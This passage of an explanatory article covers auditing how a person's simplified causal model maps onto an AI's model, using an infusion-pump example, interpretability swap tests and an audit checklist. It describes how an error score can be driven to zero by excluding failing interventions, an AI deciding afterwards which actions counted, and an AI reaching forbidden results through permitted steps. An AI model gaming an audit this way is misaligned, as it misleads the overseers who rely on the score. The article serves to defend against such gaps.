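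This table recounts the 81 interventions, with and without the additional detail about the switches.

| Human's model | Correct in every context | Misread | Unmapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump count and recovery | 41 | 4 | 36 |
| The same, with each switch in the context and soft counterparts | 73 | 8 | 0 |
| Pump count, valve and recovery | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| The same, with each switch in the context and soft counterparts | 81 | 0 | 0 |

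Adding the valve corrects all four misread interventions but leaves the number of unmapped ones unchanged. Soft counterparts give every unmapped intervention a counterpart, but they double the number of misread ones, because four more interventions that close the valve now have a counterpart with the wrong prediction. Developers who can make only one change should add the valve.

The valve makes a larger difference under Lorenz and Tull's stricter map, which translates only whole clusters, because it is now a cluster of its own. The number of mapped interventions rises from 15 to 45. The nurse's model also becomes a constructive abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's strict sense, because it no longer ignores any variable in the AI's model.

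That last result is hard to achieve outside a small example. A real infusion line also has tubing, a power supply, an alarm and software, and each could affect the patient. A person who learned about all of them would end up with the AI's model, which abstraction was meant to avoid. A sensible compromise is to add a variable only when some available action can change something the person cares about through that variable.

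### What the new variable is worth

Once the valve is added to her model, the nurse in the jammed-pumps case can predict that closing it will stop the drug. But her utility function, 10R − D, has no term for the valve. The state map cannot supply one, because it translates the AI's descriptions into hers, and she had assigned no value to a variable she had never considered.

A weight of zero would be right in the original pump example, where the valve matters only because it affects recovery, but wrong in the variant where closing the valve injures the patient without preventing recovery. In that variant, the person also needs the injury L in her model and a score for recovering with an injury.

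Even her old scores become ambiguous, because her earlier choices fit two interpretations of them. She gave 9 to a recovery with one pump running. She may have been imagining a patient without an injury, in which case that outcome is still worth 9, and an injury, which lowers the score by 20, makes it −11. Or the 9 may have been her overall judgement of recoveries as they usually turn out. In that case, if 5% of recovered patients have such an injury, a recovery without one must be worth 10 and a recovery with one −10, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.

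Once the nurse knows about the injury, somebody can use a standard method from decision theory and ask her to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble on outcomes whose utilities are already known. Under the first interpretation, with one pump running, recovery without injury has a utility of 9 and no recovery has a utility of −1. Suppose she is indifferent between certain recovery with the injury and a gamble that gives a 30% chance of recovery without injury and a 70% chance of no recovery. Recovery with the injury then has a utility of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2, so the injury lowers the utility by 7. This value is on the same scale as her other utilities, so it avoids the arbitrary zero that made a default score unreliable.

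An existing formula can also be misleading when it happens to cover a new case. If the AI connects a third pump and the nurse includes it in her count, 10R − D gives three running pumps and a recovery a score of 7. That score only extends the pattern from zero, one and two pumps. The nurse never ranked an outcome with three, and she might object strongly to a triple dose.

### Reverse Bayesianism

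Learning of a new possibility should also affect what a person believes. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover this, because it only moves probability between possibilities the person already had in mind. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory of choice for people who become aware of new acts and consequences. Their rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities.

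Suppose the nurse gives a treatment a 0.8 chance of curing the patient and a 0.2 chance of having no effect. She then learns that it can cause an allergic reaction and gives that a probability of 0.1. Under the rule, she lowers the old probabilities to 0.72 and 0.18, which keeps their ratio at four to one.

When the nurse learns of a new act, such as closing the valve, she instead splits each old possibility according to what that act would do. The probabilities of the pieces must add up to the old possibility's probability, so her beliefs about the pumps stay the same. In Karni and Vierø's theory, her utilities for old consequences also keep their relative sizes.

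This restriction is useful for a value transfer because it forbids the AI from using the discovery of a valve as a reason to change how much the nurse values recovery compared with running a pump. But it does not determine how likely the allergic reaction is or how bad an injury would be, and the transfer lacks both numbers.

The rule also has a problem when the new possibility explains something the person has already seen. Suppose a patient has not recovered although the staff switched on a pump. The nurse knows of two explanations. She assigns probability 0.9 to the pump having failed and 0.1 to the pump running but the drug not working on this infection. Then she learns about the valve, which could be closed.

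If she treats the closed valve as a third explanation, she can give it a probability of 0.5 and reduce the others to 0.45 and 0.05. The probability that the pump is running rises from 0.1 to 0.55, which seems reasonable. But she could equally treat "the pump is running" as an old possibility that now has two cases, with the valve open or closed. Its probability then has to stay at 0.1, so she can't give the closed valve more than 0.1, however well it explains what happened. The rule gives no definite answer until somebody decides which possibilities count as old.

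A defender could separate the two steps by having the nurse first extend the beliefs she had before the patient failed to recover, and then update on that failure as usual. This avoids the problem in the example, but it requires her to reconstruct those earlier beliefs, and people rarely have a record of them.

### Discovering actions by exploring

Karni and Vierø's theory starts after a person becomes aware of something new. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) asked under what conditions an agent can discover the actions it is missing. In a standard Markov decision process, or MDP, an agent repeatedly chooses actions that move it between states and earn rewards. In their version, the agent at first knows only some of the actions, but it can also choose to explore, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action.

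Let d(t) be the probability that attempt t reveals a new action, given that exactly one remains and all earlier attempts have failed. This probability may rise with t, as when someone searching a small surface for a hidden button runs out of places to look, or fall, as when a mathematician searching for a proof increasingly doubts that one exists.

Their simplest example has one state, one known action and one unknown action with a higher reward. If d(t) = 1/(t + 1)², the probability that the first t attempts all fail is

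(1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The chance that the agent has not found the better action is 75% after one attempt and about 55% after ten, and it never falls to 50%, however long the agent explores. Knowing that the action exists and how much reward it gives does not help the agent find it, just as a mathematician may know exactly how valuable a proof would be without knowing what the proof is.

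The general result depends on whether the sum d(1) + d(2) + d(3) + … is finite. If it is, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee rewards close to the best possible, apart from a technical difference when there is only one state. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that eventually gets close, even if the agent does not know how many actions there are. The agent can learn in polynomial time if the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, but learning can take exponential time if the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm.

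Random search through a finite list is one of the easy cases because d(t) is constant. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of revealing the missing action. With one state and a permitted overall failure probability of 5%, the algorithm explores until the sum of d(t) reaches ln(80), or about 4.4, which takes 439 attempts. If it has found nothing by then, it stops exploring.

One difficulty is that the agent needs to know d(t) in advance. Halpern and colleagues treat it as the agent's estimate, but the agent would be estimating something about an action it has not yet thought of. A nurse who underestimates her chance of finding new controls will search for a long time, and if she overestimates it, she will stop before she finds the valve.

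A more serious problem for a value transfer is that the algorithm learns what a new action is worth by trying it. With one state, rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 1, it has to close the valve at least 64,001 times before it treats the effects as known. Until then, it assigns the action the highest possible reward. This optimism encourages exploration, but unfamiliar actions seem to call for caution. A follow-up, *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020), even assumes that an agent can safely perform a useful action once it becomes aware of it. That may be reasonable for a robot learning to walk in a laboratory, but not for closing a valve on a patient's drug line.

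The framework also assumes that the unaware agent is the one who acts. Halpern and colleagues remark that someone who does not realise she is missing actions can ignore them. She loses only the reward they would have brought. The nurse is in a worse position, because the AI can close a valve she has never considered.

Her one advantage, though, is that the AI already knows about the valve and can tell her. If the AI describes it truthfully, she doesn't have to find it by chance or close it to learn what it does. The AI would still have to choose what to mention. Some of the votes in a single group of 33 voters can be set in so many ways that, if only one way mattered and the AI described them at random, the same formula would call for about 2.4 × 10^16 descriptions.

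## Checking a finished value transfer for gaps

Suppose a developer has built a value transfer and an auditor has to decide whether an AI may use it. The developer reports an error of zero, meaning that the person's model agreed with the AI's model on every intervention compared. The auditor may learn very little from that figure even if it is correct, because the developer chose the interventions.

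### How the error can fall to zero

Beckers and colleagues define an error for approximate abstractions, which are high-level models whose predictions may be somewhat off. The definition needs a distance d between high-level states. The error is then

min over τ_E of max over i and e of d(τ(M_L(e, i)), M_H(τ_E(e), ω_τ(i))),

where i runs over the allowed interventions and e over the contexts. For each allowed intervention in each context, one follows the two routes to a high-level result and measures how far apart they end. The error is the largest of these gaps, calculated with the context map τ_E that makes it smallest. An error of 0 means that the high-level model is a τ-abstraction.

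The error is the largest gap over the allowed interventions, so one bad prediction is enough to raise it, but predictions for excluded interventions don't count. In the pump example, let the distance between two states be the difference in D plus the difference in R. If the modeller allows all 45 interventions that have a counterpart under ω_τ, the error is 1, because the nurse's model gets R wrong for the four misread ones. If the modeller excludes those four, the error falls to 0, even though the AI can still close the valve. The 36 unmapped interventions never enter the calculation, because they have no counterpart to be compared with.

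The error also depends on the choice of distance, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the user. They note that a researcher with no interest in one variable can give it a weight of zero, so that wrong predictions about it add nothing to the error. If the distance counted only D, the nurse's model would have an error of 0 even with the valve on the list. For a value transfer, the natural distance is the difference in utility. Under 10R − D, the error on the 45 mapped interventions is 10, the full value of a recovery.

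Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest to reach that average temperature. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. Suppose that whenever the staff intervene on the pumps, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also closing the valve. The average error is then 0.001, using the distance in D and R. For an AI that has a reason to save the drug and nearly always closes the valve, the error is close to 1. An auditor who sees an average error should check whose behaviour the probabilities describe.

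All these scores compare two models, and the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the world. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the person's model is an exact abstraction of the AI's model, and the AI's model is within α of the truth, then the person's model is within kα of the truth. Here k is the largest factor by which the state map multiplies the distance between the AI's prediction and the true result, and it can be large. If the AI's model has 1,000 variables and its developers measure error as the share of variables it gets wrong, a mistake about the patient's recovery counts as 0.001. The same mistake counts as 1 in the person's model, so k is 1,000.

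### When no experiment can count against a model

An auditor who finds a wrong prediction still has to show that the model is at fault. Suppose the AI runs both pumps and closes the valve, and the patient does not recover. The auditor says the nurse's model was wrong about D←2. The developer replies that the AI also set R to 0, and that the model correctly predicts the result of (D, R)←(2, 0).

The reply looks like an excuse, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it follows from four requirements that each seem reasonable. The requirements concern when an action counts as an intervention in a model:

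1. If an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action cannot count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
4. An action that creates new dependencies between variables does not count as any intervention.

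To prove this, suppose an action counts as the intervention d. The fourth requirement ensures that it creates no new dependencies, so there is some intervention b, perhaps one that changes several variables, for which the model predicts exactly what happened. Once b is added to the list, the action counts as b by the first requirement and still counts as d by the third. The second requires the model to predict the same result for both, so its prediction for d was right.

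An action therefore counts as d only when its result matches the model's prediction for d. This is circular, and it means that any model that fits the data from before anyone intervened will pass every test. (The proof covers actions that change the probabilities of the model's variables, which are the ones a test would use.)

Avoiding this problem means dropping one of the requirements. One of the alternatives that Jørgensen and colleagues propose drops the second requirement. An action then counts as setting a variable if it gives that variable the right value and thereby changes its usual behaviour, whatever happens to the other variables. Running both pumps and closing the valve now counts as D←2 as well as (D, R)←(2, 0). The model predicts that the patient recovers under D←2, but the patient does not recover, so the auditor has refuted the model.

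This rule also rejects good models. Suppose the valve is added to the nurse's model, so that it is right about the pumps, the valve and the patient. If the AI stops both pumps and cures the patient by some other means, the action counts as D←0, for which even the improved model predicts no recovery. Jørgensen and colleagues show more generally that, under this rule, an action that changes several variables at once can refute a model that is otherwise right.

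Another of their alternatives counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. They imagine a study that pays people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, to measure the effect on the heart. If the participants also start exercising hard to offset the harm, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking alone. Smoking without the exercise is simpler, so only that would count. This rule is sensible for a medical study but risky for an audit. An AI may have good reason to act in elaborate ways, and the auditor would exclude the actions that most need checking.

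None of these rules suits every purpose, so the developer should write down which actions count as which interventions before anyone runs a test. The definitions should not depend on the results. For the pumps, the definitions could refer to the commands the AI sends to each switch and to the valve.

The audit also has to use the same rule the AI uses to look up scores. For example, closing only the valve counts as R←0 under the rule that refuted the nurse's model, and the model's prediction for R←0 is correct. But an AI that uses ω_τ looks up "do nothing" instead and gets the wrong value. An auditor who tested the model under the first rule could therefore approve a transfer that fails under ω_τ.

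A rule based on results can also give partial settings a counterpart if interventions can assign probabilities instead of constants. If the staff run pump 2 half the time, starting pump 1 counts as an intervention that makes D equal to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the nurse's model correctly predicts a recovery. Jørgensen and colleagues give a similar example with the sum of two variables, where a high-level model predicts every action correctly but is not a τ-abstraction. Failing the formal definition is therefore a reason to check a model more closely, not proof that its predictions are bad.

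Disagreements about what counts are likely to be common with AI systems. Developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human ratings or to follow a written set of principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that no shared intuition settles whether these are the same intervention. They also worry about experiments that a language model proposes and judges while a person carries them out, because the model and the person may not agree on what it means to change only one thing. An AI under audit should not decide afterwards which of its actions counted.

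### Swap tests in neural networks

Neural networks allow a more direct check, because researchers can read and set the activity of every unit. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Suppose somebody believes that a network for adding three numbers starts by adding the first two. They run it on 4 + 5 + 6 and record the activity in the part that supposedly holds 4 + 5. Then they run it on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the activity in that part with the recording. If the hypothesis is right, the network should add 9 and 3 and answer 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

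A network often spreads one variable over many units. Distributed alignment search deals with this by training a transformation T that rewrites the network's activity in new coordinates, while the network itself stays the same. If h is the activity and K picks out the coordinates for one variable, a swap produces

T⁻¹((1 − K)·T(h_target) + K·T(h_source)).

Training adjusts T until swaps give the predicted answers, and researchers then measure the accuracy on new swaps.

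This accuracy is an average over the swaps tried, so it can be 99% even if every case that matters fails, as long as those cases are rare. Each swapped-in value also comes from another ordinary input, so the test, like Lorenz and Tull's interchange abstraction, does not cover values that no input produces.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) raises a separate concern that the swaps themselves may put a network into states it never enters by itself. It also cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear transformation can align any algorithm with a network. This resembles the circularity result, because a map that can always be adjusted to fit is no evidence for the model it connects. A useful control is to repeat the whole procedure with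 a human model known to be wrong. If the wrong model scores nearly as well, the original model's score is weak evidence for it.

### States that a network never enters by itself

Swapping values between two ordinary states can create an unusual one. Suppose a network's ordinary states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, although both values are ordinary on their own. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

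They then looked for the problem in practice with three common methods:

- The first adds the average difference between two conditions to the network's activity. They tried it on 100 contexts in a Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters.
- The second replaces the activity with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activity in terms of a small number of features. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from the same language model with ordinary states.
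- The third is distributed alignment search, for which they compared 1,000 altered states with ordinary ones.

They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the ordinary states than a comparable set of ordinary states was. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not make the methods invalid. If the later layers respond to an unusual state exactly as they would to an ordinary one, the difference is harmless for most purposes.

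They also built a small network by hand to show how this can do harm. The network has three units, each of which outputs either zero or a positive number. It assigns an input to class A if the outputs sum to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two ordinary states. The experiment shifts the B states by the average difference between the classes and checks whether the network now answers A.

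| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The shift works both times, but in the first case the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive in every ordinary state. A researcher who looked only at the answers would miss this and record complete success. When Grant and colleagues moved the shifted state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states, unit 3 became inactive and the network no longer answered A, so the original shift had produced A in a way the network does not ordinarily use.

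The same shift can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a context value v. When the first B state is shifted, the network outputs A if v is below 0.75 and C if it is above. Without the shift, it does not output C at any v below 1. A test that kept v at 0.5 would therefore miss the change in output that the shift causes at 0.9. Finding every such effect would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

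Earlier work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a related problem in distributed alignment search. As Grant and colleagues summarise it, a swap can affect behaviour by combining activity that has no effect on the output with dormant activity, which does not vary between inputs. Ordinary inputs never change the dormant part, so any swap that changes it produces an unusual state.

A further experiment illustrates how little accuracy reveals. Grant and colleagues trained a small network to sort points into ten classes using two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates. They trained the transformation for the swaps in two ways. One rewarded it for producing the predicted answers, and the other for keeping each altered state close to the average of the ordinary states with the same values.

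| What the transformation was trained for | Accuracy of swaps | Distance from ordinary states |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answers | 99.7% | 0.032 |
| Closeness to ordinary states | 99.88% | 0.007 |

The accuracies are almost the same, but the distances differ by a factor of more than four. When the researchers trained on one group of classes and tested on another, the distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new group. Larger distances went with lower accuracy. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty for unusual states reduced the distance without lowering the accuracy.

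This evidence is useful but comes mostly from toy networks. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling harmful differences from harmless ones, and that reducing the distance lowers the risk of hidden effects without ruling them out. They recommend reporting any unusual states that could affect later layers and repeating tests in different contexts.

Another limitation is that the swaps test whether an algorithm describes what happens inside a network, while a value transfer needs a map from the AI's model of the world to a person's. The swaps cannot show what a closed valve does to a patient, but they can help an auditor check whether a state map interprets the AI's predictions correctly, for example whether the activity that supposedly represents "the patient recovers" has the effects it should.

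A researcher who wants to explain a network's ordinary behaviour has good reason to avoid unusual states, but an auditor cannot avoid them. The valve never closes by itself, so every test that closes it creates a state that would not otherwise occur. It makes sense to run tests both close to ordinary states and far from them, and to report the two separately. The close tests show whether the map describes how things normally work, and the far ones show whether it still holds after the AI has done something new.

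### An ordered checklist

The order of the steps matters, because a developer who starts from the map will tend to list only actions that the map covers.

1. List what the AI can actually do. Start from its controls, permissions and means of communication, and include combinations and sequences of actions. Write down which intervention each action counts as before testing anything, and keep a separate list of actions that no intervention in the AI's model describes.
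2. Compute the domain of the intervention map, meaning the set of listed interventions that have a counterpart. Use the map that the AI will use. If the transfer relies on outcome evaluation, compute the domain of the state map as well, and look for results that have no description.
3. Test interventions on ignored variables. Set each one to each of its values, alone and together with mapped interventions, in as many contexts as possible. Then show the person pairs of low-level states that have the same high-level description, and ask whether the difference matters to them.
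4. State the rule for everything else and test it. Add a constant to all the utilities and check that the AI's choices stay the same. Check whether the AI can reach a forbidden result by a series of permitted steps.
5. Report coverage beside error. Give the number of listed interventions that the map covers, the error on those, and the reason for every intervention that somebody removed from the list.

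The third step has two halves because a comparison of predictions would miss something like the patient's lasting injury.

It is also the step where the work grows fastest. With 20 ignored variables that each take two values, there are about 3.5 billion ways to set some and leave the others alone. Testing them one or two at a time takes 800 interventions in each context, which is manageable but misses any effect that needs three or more changes at once. Random sampling can help. If the auditor samples 300 actions at random from a trial and finds no wrong predictions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such actions have one, but only while the AI goes on acting as it did in the trial.

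### Auditing the pumps

Suppose the AI can switch each pump on or off and can open or close the valve, but cannot set the patient's recovery directly. It then has 27 available interventions, including "do nothing", instead of the 81 in its model. The auditor also lists two actions that don't correspond to any intervention: rewiring the valve and connecting a third pump.

The map ω_τ covers 15 of the 27 interventions. The other 12 set one pump and leave the other alone.

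The valve is the only ignored variable. Ten of the mapped interventions set it, and running each of them in all four contexts takes 40 tests. The nurse's model gives a wrong prediction in 15 of these, always after the AI has closed the valve. If the auditor had tested closing the valve only when the staff had switched off both pumps, the prediction would have been right and the audit would have missed the problem.

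Suppose the developer forbids every unmapped intervention. This rule passes the test of adding a constant to the utilities, but it still permits all four misread interventions, so the auditor should reject the transfer.

The last step of the checklist shows how the developer's several possible responses differ. The error in this table uses the distance in utility.

| Version of the transfer | Interventions covered | Error on those covered |
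|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 15 of 27 | 10 |
| Four misread interventions removed from the list | 11 of 27 | 0 |
| Valve added to the nurse's model | 15 of 27 | 0 |
| Valve added, with each switch in the context and soft counterparts | 27 of 27 | 0 |

The last three versions are equally good if we compare only their error. But unless something like a lock stops the AI from closing the valve, the second version is the same as the first, except that its score leaves out the failures.

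Even the last version does not cover rewiring the valve or connecting a third pump. The auditor can't express these as a share of all such actions, because nobody knows how many there are. The audit should list each one by name, along with whatever prevents the AI from taking it.
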